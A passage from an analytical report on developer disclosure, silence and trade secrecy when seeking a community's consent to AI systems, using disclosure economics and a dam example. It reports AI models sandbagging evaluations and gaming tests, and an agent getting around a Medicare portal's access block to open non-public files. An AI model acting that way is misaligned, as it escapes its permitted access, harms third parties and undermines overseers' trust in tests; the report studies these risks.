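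*Small-Scale Experiments* also describes a more encouraging result from Mayilvahanan and colleagues. They found that a model's loss corresponds to its abilities as long as the training data stays the same, even if the developer changes the model's size, architecture or training settings. A developer can therefore train several small models on its own data to help forecast the abilities of a large one. Outsiders who don't know what the data is can't do the same. So an ability may look unpredictable to a community mainly because the data is secret, and if the developer has made a forecast, it is withholding that too.

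Some abilities appear only when people find a new way to use a model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers, which models did much better once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. Once a model exists, though, anyone with access to it can test whether it can add or write in the villagers' language. An ability can therefore be unpredictable when a community agrees to future updates, but only untested once an update arrives.

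### What undecidability does and does not prove

A developer might also cite mathematics when telling a community that nobody can know what the system will do. The most relevant result is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. According to the theorem, if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether that program has the property.

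Suppose a checker could determine, for every program, whether it would ever order a dam to open all its gates. For any program P that has nothing to do with dams, we could write a new program that runs P and then gives the order. The new program gives the order exactly when P finishes, so the checker could determine whether any such P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that, so the checker cannot exist.

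The theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but it's still possible to check particular programs. For example, a one-line program that prints "closed" and stops will clearly never open the gates. Programmers can also build checkers that return "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", which are useful as long as they don't return "don't know" too often.

Rice's theorem is even less of an obstacle for a system like the one on the village's river. If the system takes a fixed set of readings, performs a fixed number of calculations and outputs a release, it always finishes, so engineers could in principle test every possible input. But ten readings with 1,000 possible values each give 10³⁰ combinations, which would take about 30 trillion years to test at a billion per second. Engineers can sometimes avoid testing each input by proving that something holds for a whole range of inputs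 at once. They can also limit the release physically. For example, if a mechanical stop prevents the gates from opening more than halfway, the villagers can learn the largest possible release without any analysis of the model.

An AI agent that writes notes to itself, runs other programs and keeps working indefinitely is more like the programs Rice's theorem covers, though its developer can still limit how long it runs and what it can access. The theorem doesn't cover effects outside the computer, such as how many young fish survive.

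Bengio and colleagues make the weaker but better-supported claim that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Better methods could change this, so a developer who cites undecidability to a community is presenting a practical difficulty as a permanent one.

### When tests stop working

A more immediate difficulty is that a model may react to the test itself. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. In some experiments, models have done worse in evaluations than in other settings, which researchers call sandbagging. These experiments may not reflect ordinary use, but they weaken any argument that a system is safe because it passed its tests.

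This also undermines Li and colleagues' estimate of unseen failures, which holds only if real use resembles the tests. If a model behaves differently whenever it detects a test, more tests of the same kind won't fix the error. Testers could make their tests look more like ordinary work, or watch the system in a small trial in real use with someone ready to stop it. If neither is feasible before the decision, the model's behaviour outside tests is unpredictable for the time being.

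Models can also become too capable for a test to measure. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the "time horizon" of AI agents, which is the length of task they complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. The report by Bengio and colleagues cited evidence that the best agents had a time horizon of just over two hours on software tasks. In May 2026, METR said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The behaviour of such agents on a month-long project is untested. Evaluators could set longer tasks, but a task that takes an expert a month is expensive to write and slow to check, and a newer model may be released before the results are ready.

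### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent at OpenAI opened non-public files on a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what followed from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages that a minister released in November.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
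| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | Nobody, though OpenAI has a record |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | OpenAI (the email goes unnoticed until the next day) |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness in the portal | OpenAI and the agency |
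| 24 September | The government announces the breach | The public |

Some reports date the breach to 18 June, because it was still 18 June in the United States.

An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, when the portal blocked its access to certain information, the agent found a way around the block. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, but that the agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

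The breach is best treated as untested until OpenAI found it, and as secret after that. OpenAI already had a record of it, but finding it took a review of billions of test and training runs, which the company began after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI was withholding the information from 12 August at the latest, and sent its email 29 days after that date. It may have needed some of that time to check what had happened, which might excuse part of the delay, but Services Australia still had a weakness in its portal that it didn't know about.

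The government then took two weeks to tell the public, though it had a better reason to wait because it first had to confirm the weakness and deal with it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay but also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Australia might therefore have discovered the breach in June without OpenAI's help.

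Nobody could have foreseen that this agent would get into this portal on that morning, but the general risk was easier to foresee. By February, Bengio and colleagues had reported that models were exploiting loopholes in tests more often, and that autonomous agents make it harder for people to step in before harm occurs. A developer could have built an imitation website that refuses access, asked the agent a question whose answer was on the blocked site, and counted how often it stopped. If OpenAI ran no such test, the risk was untested, but if its staff had seen agents get around refusals in earlier runs, OpenAI was withholding information about the risk before the breach.

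A defender of OpenAI could reply that ordinary tests would have missed the behaviour. If an agent does something once in every 100 million runs, a billion runs will produce about ten cases, but a test of 10,000 runs has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of showing one. This is a good argument against relying on general testing. It is a weaker argument against testing with the imitation website, because a test made up entirely of refusals should show the behaviour far more often than a random sample of the agent's work.

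OpenAI was running the agent for its own purposes and hadn't asked anyone in Australia to consent to it. But a hospital deciding in late August whether to use an OpenAI agent would have had good reason to ask about such incidents, and wouldn't have learned of this one from the company's published policies. In the 2025 index, OpenAI had earned five of the seven points for monitoring after release, a category that covers how a company reports security incidents and coordinates with governments. A company earns those points by publishing its arrangements, regardless of how long it then takes to tell the people affected.

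## What a developer's silence or claimed ignorance tells a community

Suppose the villagers ask the dam company how its system did in the flood tests, and the company either doesn't reply or says it doesn't know. The villagers still have to vote, and they can learn something from getting no answer. Economists have studied how much in disclosure theory, which mostly concerns sellers facing buyers and managers facing investors. In this theory, how bad a sign silence is depends on what reasons a developer might have for it besides bad results, such as protecting a trade secret or having nothing to report.

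### When silence gives everything away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted the apples. The seller can say as little as he likes but can't lie. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because if it held three apples, he would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they should assume exactly six. He therefore does best by giving the exact number, even though no law requires it.

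Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal each piece of data about his product. The buyer's best attitude is what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

In an invented example, many companies sell dam systems to the village, and the quality q of each system is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The village offers better terms for better systems, so each company wants the village to value its system as highly as possible. The village values a silent company's system at the average quality of all silent companies' systems.

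If every company stayed silent, that average would be 0.5, so each company above 0.5 would gain by disclosing its quality. The companies still silent would then average 0.25, which gives those between 0.25 and 0.5 a reason to disclose. The average halves each time, until only a company with a quality of 0 has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this process unravelling.

Unravelling requires that disclosure cost nothing and that the village know the company has the information and be able to check what it discloses. If AI met these conditions, developers would publish almost everything, but Wan and colleagues' transparency index shows that they don't. Grossman argued that a law requiring disclosure is unnecessary when disclosure is free, but he advised treating that conclusion with "extreme caution" because his theorem fails when disclosure is costly.

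### When speaking costs something

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia published a model in which a manager who discloses information incurs a cost. Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that this can be the cost of producing or verifying the information, or a "proprietary" cost, such as the harm when competitors learn it. Disclosing a trade secret has a proprietary cost.

Let disclosure cost each dam company c, and let v be the value the village gives to silence. A company with quality q gets q − c if it discloses and v if it doesn't. The company that is indifferent between the two has some quality T, so

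T − c = v

All the companies below T stay silent. Their qualities are spread evenly between 0 and T, so they average T/2, and the village sets v = T/2. Substituting this gives

T − c = T/2, so T = 2c

If c is 0.2, companies whose systems are worth less than 0.4 stay silent, and the village values a silent company's system at 0.2. An average system is worth 0.5, so silence still lowers the village's estimate, but no longer to zero. If c is 0.5 or more, no company discloses anything, and the village learns nothing from silence.

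Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, confirms that the threshold in Verrecchia's model rises with the cost of disclosure. He adds Verrecchia's later result that the threshold falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information does a firm more harm. A company that has simulated 10,000 floods therefore has less excuse for silence than one that has simulated ten. Zhu points out, in slides on Verrecchia's paper, that the cost may also fall with time. If revealing a secret about an old dam model costs only 0.05, the threshold drops to 0.1, so the village should think worse of a company that still won't discuss a model it replaced two years ago.

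The village has to know c to make this calculation, and the company has a reason to exaggerate it. Suppose the village believes that disclosure costs 0.2, and so values a silent company at 0.2, but disclosure actually costs 0.05. Every company with a value below 0.25 will then stay silent. These companies average 0.125, so the village overvalues them. A company can therefore profit from a false claim of confidentiality without saying anything false about the system itself.

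The cost also depends on what the secret is. According to Smith, Verrecchia's model is often criticized for treating the cost as the same for good and bad news. If good news about a firm discourages its competitors, the firm has good reason to publish it, and unravelling returns. If the news would help competitors or attract new ones, the firm tends to keep quiet. A good flood record is probably the first kind of news, because it makes the company harder to compete with, while the training method that produced the record is the second kind. The village should therefore be more suspicious when a company hides its results than when it hides its methods.

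Smith also mentions work by Wagenhofer (1990), in which firms disclose only moderately good news because very good news would provoke someone to act against them. A company that won't discuss its system's profits, for instance, may be hiding profits high enough to make the village ask for a larger share.

Companies as a group would do better if none of them disclosed. When c is 0.2, 60% of them disclose, at an average cost of 0.12 across all companies. The village's valuations average 0.5 whether or not companies disclose, so the companies keep an average of 0.38 instead of 0.5. An industry might therefore prefer a custom of secrecy, even if the companies with the best systems would each rather disclose. The village is better off with disclosure because it needs to tell a system worth 0.9 from one worth 0.1.

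### How concealers hide among the ignorant

Trade secrets can't explain all silence, since managers also withhold information that competitors couldn't use. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why they do. In the one that Smith presents, the manager may not have the information, and a manager who lacks it can't prove that they lack it. Milgrom had assumed that a buyer could verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", while Dye models the case where nobody can.

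Suppose that disclosure is free again for the dam companies, and that each company knows its quality with probability 0.75. The village can't tell whether a silent company is ignorant or hiding something, so it gives every silent company the same value, v. A company that knows its quality discloses if q is above v, so the threshold T now equals v.

The silent companies are a mixture. A quarter of all companies know nothing, and these average 1/2. Another ¾T know that they are below the threshold, and these average T/2. The average over both groups is

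T = (¼ · ½ + ¾T · T/2) / (¼ + ¾T)

Multiplying both sides by the denominator, and then by 8, gives 2T + 6T² = 1 + 3T², or

3T² + 2T − 1 = (3T − 1)(T + 1) = 0

The only positive solution is T = 1/3. With 120 companies, the result looks like this:

| Companies | Number | Their average quality | Average value the village gives them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Know their quality and disclose it | 60 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
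| Know their quality and hide it | 30 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Don't know their quality | 30 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The village judges the 60 silent companies correctly on average, because their true average is 1/3. But it rates each ignorant company 1/6 below the true average for ignorant companies, and each concealer 1/6 above the true average for concealers. Concealment therefore harms the companies that are honestly ignorant, but not those that disclose.

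If p is the probability that a company doesn't know, the same steps give T = √p / (1 + √p).

| Chance that a company doesn't know | Value of silence |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.09 |
| 25% | 0.33 |
| 64% | 0.44 |
| 100% | 0.50 |

The two ends of this table correspond to the two barriers. Silence is the worst possible sign if the company certainly has the answer and could give it freely, but the village learns nothing from it if the effect is unpredictable, because every company is then ignorant. In between, even a 1% chance that a company is ignorant lets the worst 9% of informed companies hide what they know by staying silent.

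Real developers may have both excuses, secrecy and ignorance. If the disclosure cost is 0.2 and each company has a 25% chance of being ignorant, informed companies with systems worth less than about 0.56 stay silent, and a silent company's system is worth about 0.36 on average. Two-thirds of all companies would then say nothing, including some with better systems than average.

The same change in conditions can also have opposite effects on disclosure, depending on which of the two excuses applies. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, model a manager facing investors who have some information of their own. If the manager is known to have information but disclosing it is costly, disclosure becomes more likely as trading in the stock becomes easier. If investors aren't sure the manager has information, easier trading can make disclosure less likely. An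 outsider who misjudges why a firm is silent may therefore misjudge what would lead it to disclose.

The village can choose questions that make it hard for a company to claim ignorance. Any company can easily say it doesn't know how the system will behave over twenty years. But a company almost always knows what it has done, so it would find it much harder to avoid a question about which flood tests it has run.

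In Dye's model, saying "we don't know" is no better than saying nothing, since a company hiding what it knows can say it too. In practice, a false claim of ignorance is a lie that may be exposed if someone later finds a test in the company's files. A written statement that no test exists is therefore somewhat better evidence than silence, especially if the company would be penalized if it were false. The villagers should also notice if a company says "we don't know" in a meeting but refuses to write it down.

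### What proof of ignorance is worth

If the 30 ignorant companies could prove that they had run no tests, the village would value them at 1/2 instead of 1/3. Any company still silent would then have to be concealing its results, so unravelling would resume and the other 90 companies would disclose. If only 15 of the 30 could prove it, the value of silence would fall from 0.33 to about 0.27, which would give the remaining ignorant companies more reason to look for proof. Honest developers therefore have an interest in reliable records of what they have tested, such as a register or an audit.

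The figure of 1/2 is based on the assumption that the village cares only about averages. A village that has lost people to a flood may prefer a system it knows is mediocre to one that could be excellent or terrible. It would value a system proven to be untested at less than 1/2, but still more than one whose developer conceals test results.

Sometimes a company can't cheaply prove anything about its system beforehand, but everyone will be able to see if it fails. Grossman studies warranties for this case and shows that full compensation for breakdowns makes the buyer indifferent to the product's quality, so a rational buyer will read any lesser offer as a sign that the seller expects trouble. If a flood caused by the system would cost the village 100, a company offering full compensation would expect to pay 2 a year on average if it thinks such a flood will happen in 2% of years, and 10 a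 year if it thinks one will happen in 10%.

A community learns less from whether a company offers a warranty if the company itself may not know the risk. Grossman assumes that the seller knows the probability of a breakdown, but an honest company that doesn't know it might refuse to offer a warranty because it can't work out what the warranty would cost. His argument also requires that full compensation be possible, which it isn't when a fisher drowns.

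### Whether people are sceptical enough

In all these calculations the village correctly infers what silence means. Grossman stresses that buyers can make this inference without long experience with the seller, just by thinking about which sellers would gain by saying nothing.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver, who then acted. Participants played at computer terminals without talking, and were told that their cash earnings depended on their own decisions, other people's decisions and chance. The experimenters also asked them what they believed.

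Senders disclosed good information and withheld bad information. How much they withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback. The senders who stayed silent had therefore correctly judged that silence would work.

In the dam example, suppose disclosure is free and every company knows its quality, but the village only partly accounts for the fact that worse companies stay silent. It values silence midway between 0.5, the average of all companies, and the true average of the silent ones. If companies below T stay silent, then T = ½ · ½ + ½ · T/2, which gives T = 1/3. The silent companies average only 1/6, so the village values them at twice their true quality. In Dye's model the village also values silence at 1/3, but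 there 1/3 is the silent companies' true average.

A community usually lacks repeated feedback. A village decides about its dam once, and may not learn for years what the company left unsaid. An adviser who has watched many such decisions could supply some of the missing scepticism. The experiment is weaker evidence about how suspicious people would be when their own river is at stake, or about villagers who already distrust the company and might be too sceptical.

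Senders also don't always behave as the theory predicts. Smith cites Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020), who found that voluntary disclosure models can't explain how often managers forecast bad news. Managers may want a reputation for frankness, or fear a lawsuit if they stay silent. OpenAI, for instance, told the Australian government about the Medicare breach, which the government's systems had missed.

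Even a sceptical community may not have time to read everything a developer could disclose. In a second version of Milgrom's game, the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. If the dam company has run 20 flood tests and the villagers have time to read about three, it will show them the best three. The villagers should assume that none of the other 17 went better than the worst of those three, but they can't tell from this whether the others were slightly worse or disastrous.

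Unravelling also depends on someone asking the right question. Grossman concedes in a footnote that a legal duty to disclose seems useful when a buyer "literally has no idea of what to ask", as with the many possible defects of a house. But he warns that under a broad duty, sellers who fear lawsuits may disclose so much, some of it irrelevant, that buyers can no longer judge quality from it. The village could then receive the failed flood test but miss it among hundreds of pages of other disclosures.

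### When developers avoid finding out

Developers decide which tests to run, so whether a company knows its quality isn't just a matter of luck, as we have assumed so far. A developer that would have to publish a bad result may prefer not to have it, which is known as strategic ignorance. Whatever this implies about blame and consent, it changes what the village can infer when a developer says "we haven't tested that".

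Take a dam company that hasn't tested its system and has no idea how good it is. As before, three-quarters of companies know their quality, nobody has to disclose anything, and the village values silence at 1/3. If the company tests its system, it can publish a result above 1/3 and hide one below. Its expected value is then

⅓ · ⅓ + ⅔ · ⅔ = 5/9

because a third of the time it hides the result and gets 1/3, and two-thirds of the time it publishes a result that averages 2/3. Without the test it gets 1/3. The test is therefore worth 2/9, or about 0.22, to the company.

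Now suppose a law makes every company publish the results of any test it runs, and every company obeys. Only companies that haven't tested stay silent, so the village values silence at 1/2. A company that tests must publish whatever it finds, and the results also average 1/2. On average, then, the company gains nothing by testing, and it won't test if testing costs anything. The law makes claims of ignorance honest, but it also lets companies stay ignorant without the village marking them down for it.

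The duty could make the river more dangerous, because the company's lawyers might advise against simulating a drought. Without the duty, the engineers might have run the simulation, kept a bad result to themselves and fixed the fault.

The incentive is even stronger if the village makes a yes-or-no decision. If it accepts any system with an expected quality of at least 0.4, it will accept every untested system, since their expected quality is 0.5, but only 60% of tested ones. If it required 0.6 instead, it would reject every untested system, while a company that tested would have a 40% chance of passing. A community that accepts untested systems by default therefore gives developers a reason not to test.

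This pessimistic result depends on companies having no idea how good their systems are, but engineers usually have some idea. If testing is cheap, companies that expect a good result will test, and the village can infer that the others were less hopeful. Unravelling then starts again, this time over whether to test. The village should therefore treat a company's failure to run a cheap and obvious test much as it treats silence. It can't draw this inference about an unpredictable effect, because there was no test for the company to avoid.

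That inference again relies on the village being sceptical, and on its knowing which tests were feasible. A duty to test relies on neither, so it should accompany a duty to disclose. With both duties in place, the company can no longer choose not to know, and its silence is again a sign that it is hiding something.

The value of a duty to test depends on which tests it specifies. If the law requires only a test for drought and leaves the details to the company, the company can simulate one mild summer and truthfully report that the system did well. The villagers remember which summers the river nearly dried up, so they would be better placed to choose the years.

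## How far confidentiality can justify telling a community less

If the villagers choose which drought years to test the system on, they have good reason not to tell the company, because its engineers could tune the system to those years. So confidentiality isn't always a way of keeping people from what they need to know. A developer may also have secrets it can reasonably keep, even from a community whose consent it wants. What it can withhold, from whom and for how long depends on its reason for secrecy.

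| Reason | What it can justify withholding | From whom | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competitive advantage | Training methods, such as how the developer filters its data | Rivals, and people who might tell them | Until rivals catch up or the method is obsolete |
| Prevention of gaming | The questions in an evaluation | The developers whose models will face them | Until the testers retire the questions |
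| Security | How to exploit a weakness | Everyone except those who have to repair it | Until the repair |
| Dangerous knowledge | Detailed results of a biological-risk test | Everyone without a role in reducing the risk | Possibly for good |
| Privacy of third parties | Names in an incident log | Everyone except the people named | As long as those people want |
| Bargaining position | The most the developer would pay for a licence | The other party | Until the bargaining is over |

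None of these reasons covers how often a system fails or whom its failures hurt.

### Competitive advantage

A company is less likely to spend years on a new training method if a rival can copy it in a week. That is a good reason to hide the method, but a weak one to hide the results. A rival that learns that the dam system misjudges two floods in a hundred can't use that figure to build a better system. It can use the figure in a sales pitch, but only because buyers want to know how often the system is wrong.

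Training data is a less clear case. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, argue that the EU's definition of a trade secret generally suits structured, bounded know-how better than diffuse collections assembled from public sources. By that reasoning, a developer has a stronger claim to keep secret how it filtered web pages than the fact that it used them. Exclusive sources are the hardest case. If a company finds and licenses a little-known archive of recordings, a rival could profit from learning which archive it was, but the elders on the recordings need that information too.

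Villasenor argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Trade Secrets, and the Challenge of Transparency* that designers should be able to hold trade-secret rights in AI algorithms whose workings they can't explain. But to sue someone for taking such an algorithm, they would have to be able to get enough information to describe it. A company that could describe its algorithm to a court could presumably also describe it, in confidence, to the villagers' hydrologist.

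In the UK, a trade secret has no time limit as long as it stays secret and commercially valuable, according to the UK government. Rivals often end the secrecy by taking the product apart or inventing the same thing themselves. Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg (2026) point out that rivals often can't do either with software that makes decisions about people. Its decisions are scattered among thousands of applicants, so only the operator sees enough of them to work out how it behaves. The operator may also be the only one with the data that a rival would need to build something similar. The secret can then last much longer than the company needs to recover its investment. A community that agrees to go without some information should therefore ask for a date on which it will receive it.

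### Gaming

Developers and public agencies often say that people would "game" a system if they knew how it worked, making themselves look more eligible than they are. Cofone and Strandburg accept that this can happen, but only if four conditions are met. The system has to rely on a loose stand-in for what it is supposed to measure. People have to be able to change the characteristic it uses. The change has to be easy enough to be worth making, and it has to improve their score without making them more eligible.

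Suppose the council's housing software treats a long stay at one address as a sign of a reliable tenant. Applicants could easily give their parents' address without becoming better tenants, so the council has a reason to keep the rule quiet, but also a reason to find a better one. If the software counts unpaid rent instead, applicants who hear about it may pay what they owe, which the council should welcome. Nobody outside the company can game the choice of training data or the goal the designers set, because outsiders control neither.

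The argument that secrecy prevents gaming is sometimes used where it makes little sense. New York City assigns children to schools by a combination of priority rules and random numbers, and Cofone and Strandburg report that officials defended keeping the process secret partly on the grounds that parents would game it. Parents might exploit the priority rules, but they can't influence a random number. The argument is weaker still on the river, because fishers can't change how much it rains.

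Evaluation questions are the strongest case for this kind of secrecy, because models can memorise them. But the developer is the party that shouldn't see them. An independent tester can hold the questions, tell the community what they cover, and publish old ones after replacing them. If the developer wrote the test, fear of gaming doesn't justify withholding the score.

### Security and dangerous knowledge

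The dam company might say that anyone who knows how the gate controls work could attack them. Security researchers generally distrust systems that rely on a secret design for protection, a practice called "security by obscurity". In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military communication system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later advised designers to assume that the enemy knows the system.

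Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, explain why depending on secrecy for security is dangerous, and ask what AI developers could learn from this. They concede that hiding a design can help, since attackers first have to work out what they are attacking. But a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, so an attacker may still find it while the owner feels safe. Secrecy also keeps out people who might have reported the flaw, and designers elsewhere who might have learned to avoid it. They also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix bugs promptly.

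The field's usual compromise is coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a weakness tells the developer privately, then publishes it after giving the developer time to fix it. The villagers could accept the same delay in learning how someone might take over the gates. They should still hear immediately about the weakness and whether to stay out of the river until the company has repaired it.

Secrecy that mixes security with commerce is harder to justify. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, warned in 2025 that bills before state legislatures would generally let AI developers cut potentially safety-critical information from their published safety protocols. A company could then remove a passage because it was commercially valuable, even if readers needed it to judge the danger.

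Biological-risk results differ from software flaws because developers can't patch the human body. If a test finds that a model can help someone make a pathogen more infectious, the detailed report may be a set of instructions, and a ninety-day disclosure delay won't make it harmless. The lesson that security shouldn't depend on secrecy doesn't carry over well, since it assumes that designers can build a system that withstands an attacker who knows how it works. It seems right to keep the steps and the prompts from the public, perhaps permanently.

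A town deciding whether to host an AI-run biology laboratory needs to know that someone tested whether the model would help with dangerous procedures, who tested it, whether it gave meaningful help, and what now prevents it from doing so. The town does not need to know the steps of those procedures. Disclosing even this much might tell criminals which model to use, which may be a good reason for the developer to say nothing until its safeguards work. But then the developer also has a good reason not to ask for the town's consent yet.

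### Privacy and bargaining position

An incident log from another river may name an operator who fell asleep and a family that lost its boat. The company can remove the names and still disclose how many incidents there were. Removing names may not be enough in a small place, because if only one family fishes below the gates, any report of an injury there identifies them. The company can then ask the family whether it can share the report, and they may want other villages to know. Privacy is also no reason to withhold information from the people it protects, so a developer can't cite the speakers' privacy when the speakers ask whether it has their recordings.

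A company that wants to license a community's recordings doesn't have to reveal the most it would pay, just as the community doesn't have to reveal the least it would accept. But if the company plans to sell the resulting speech model to call centres, it has to say so, even though the speakers will probably ask for more money. The plan is part of what the speakers would be agreeing to, unlike the company's spending limit. Hiding who will profit is particularly hard to defend when the speakers are an Indigenous people, because free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) covers benefit-sharing.

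### Secret or consent

A developer might accept these limits and still insist that the law entitles it to keep its trade secrets. It may be right about the law, but there is an argument that this doesn't help it obtain consent:

1. Trade-secret law protects a holder against rivals and others who would take or use the secret dishonestly.
2. That protection gives the holder no claim to anyone's agreement.
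3. A community's consent is valid only if the consent seeker discloses the material facts it knows.
4. So a developer may keep a material fact secret from a community or obtain its valid consent, but not both.

International trade law supports the first premise. *Into Uncharted Waters* (Kilic, 2024) discusses TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which requires countries to let holders of undisclosed information stop others from acquiring or using it "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". US negotiators wanted the agreement to recognise trade secrets as property, but the drafters treated protecting them as a matter of preventing unfair competition. A village does not compete unfairly by asking about flood tests before it votes.

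US law treats trade secrets as intellectual property, but the second premise holds there too. A landowner who keeps a buyer's surveyor off the land can't then insist that the buyer go through with the purchase.

The third premise has exceptions, such as the blinded drug trial and the researcher who openly declines to discuss her marriage, but neither applies to a failed flood test. The villagers haven't considered and accepted what the test might show, and they could drown as a result of the failure.

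On Dougherty's account, consent is still valid despite a hidden fact if the village would have agreed to the same terms had it known. A developer could keep the fact secret and hope that the village would have agreed, but it would have to reveal the fact to show this. The developer might therefore have valid consent, but it isn't entitled to claim or rely on it while it keeps the secret.

A company can keep information secret from its rivals without keeping it secret from the community. Information remains a trade secret when its holder shares it with people who are bound to keep it confidential, as companies do with their own employees. If a delegate whom the villagers trust can read about the failed test on those terms, the company can keep the test from rivals and still obtain consent. It has to choose between secrecy and consent only when it wants to keep the test from the community itself.

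Under this argument, no one has to disclose anything. A company can keep its secret by withdrawing the proposal. If the law allows it to run the dam without the village's consent, it can do so openly, but it can't tell investors or the government that the village agreed.

### Rivals, leverage and innovation

A company could rightly object that telling a village meeting is the same as telling its rivals, since three hundred people won't keep a secret and a competitor could send someone. But there are other ways to disclose. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the EU's AI Act for failing to distinguish public disclosure from confidential disclosure to regulators, and links the fear of reverse engineering and competitive harm to public disclosure. A community falls between the public and a regulator. It is too large to swear to secrecy, and its members have to talk to each other before they decide.

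The company can deal with this by sorting the facts according to who can use them. Every fisher needs to know that the gates may open late, so the company has to accept that its rivals will find out too. Only an expert could use the simulation code, so the company can give it to a delegate in confidence. Levine's *Trade Secrets with Secrets* notes that disclosing trade-secret information about AI doesn't necessarily reveal a system's inner workings, and contrasts it with the formulas used in hydraulic fracturing. A competitor could mix a fracking fluid from its formula but couldn't rebuild a model from its error rates.

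Another worry is that a community would demand secrets, such as source code, in order to be paid to drop the demand. COMMUNIA's *Transparency is no threat to business secrets* (2024) raised a similar concern about copyright holders. The advocacy group opposed limiting transparency about AI training data to copyright holders, because they would do little with the information except use it as leverage against developers. It wanted the public to have the information too. Public disclosure also weakens that leverage, because developers have no reason to pay someone to withhold information that is already public.

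Materiality also limits the problem. The villagers can reasonably ask for information that could change their vote or their conditions, and should be able to say roughly how. If they can't, the company may refuse without endangering their consent. Sometimes the two sides will disagree about whether a secret matters. *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox* notes that it is hard to know whether a secret deserves protection without first revealing it. Someone independent would have to examine the secret to settle the disagreement. A community that asks for more money because it is free to refuse isn't abusing anything, and would have that leverage even if the company had no secrets.

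The objection about innovation is more serious because slower innovation could harm people outside the village, including those whom a better system would have saved from a flood. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) reports that critics of a California law on disclosing training data think it stifles innovation, although the law requires only high-level information.

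Cofone and Strandburg reply that secrecy encourages innovation only where developers couldn't otherwise recover what they spent. A town that commissions custom screening software pays for its development through the contract, so the vendor doesn't need secrecy. A vendor with an off-the-shelf product has a better case for secrecy, though a head start, a patent or copyright may be enough to recover its costs. Cofone and Strandburg also cite studies in which better disclosure in patents led to more follow-on innovation by others. This is only indirect evidence about AI, because patent holders keep exclusive rights after they publish, unlike a developer that reveals a training method.

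Trade secrecy can also affect what kind of innovation the market rewards. Markets reward better products only if buyers can tell which ones are better, and buyers of screening software may not be able to tell even after years of use. A town never sees how the applicants it turned away would have behaved as tenants. If vendors can also hide their error rates, they may gain more from improving their sales pitch than from reducing errors.

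Some useful systems may still never be built because communities insist on knowing about their faults. It is hard to say how many, but the people who needed them would be worse off. A government might decide that these people's need justifies going ahead without the village's consent. That would at least be more honest than hiding the faults and treating the village's vote as consent.

### Who should decide what stays secret

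Scholars who think AI companies keep too much secret disagree about the remedy. Kilic argues that trade secrets lack the defined limits and exceptions of patents and copyright, and wants public-interest exceptions written into the law. Keller and Aplin (2026), in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, share the concern about public understanding of AI but argue against exempting whole areas of public interest from trade-secret protection. They expect such exemptions to be uncertain, too broad and ineffective. They see the public's right to know as dynamic and driven by the public itself, and think third-party participation and public-interest stewardship would serve it better.

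An exception for "AI in flood safety" could have all three faults. The company and the village might spend years disputing whether young fish are a matter of flood safety. The exception might expose the login procedures for the gates along with the test results. The villagers might receive a file of hydraulic coefficients that none of them can understand. Under a stewardship arrangement, a public institute of hydrology might instead hold the files, explain them, and consult them again whenever the fishers had a new question.

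For consent, though, it matters whom the steward serves. An institute that serves the public at large may give more weight to a city that wants cheap electricity than to a village that wants safe fishing. A steward also needs access to the files, and it depends on the company's goodwill for that access unless a law already limits the company's secrecy. So stewardship may be a good replacement for broad exceptions, but it probably can't replace legal duties altogether.

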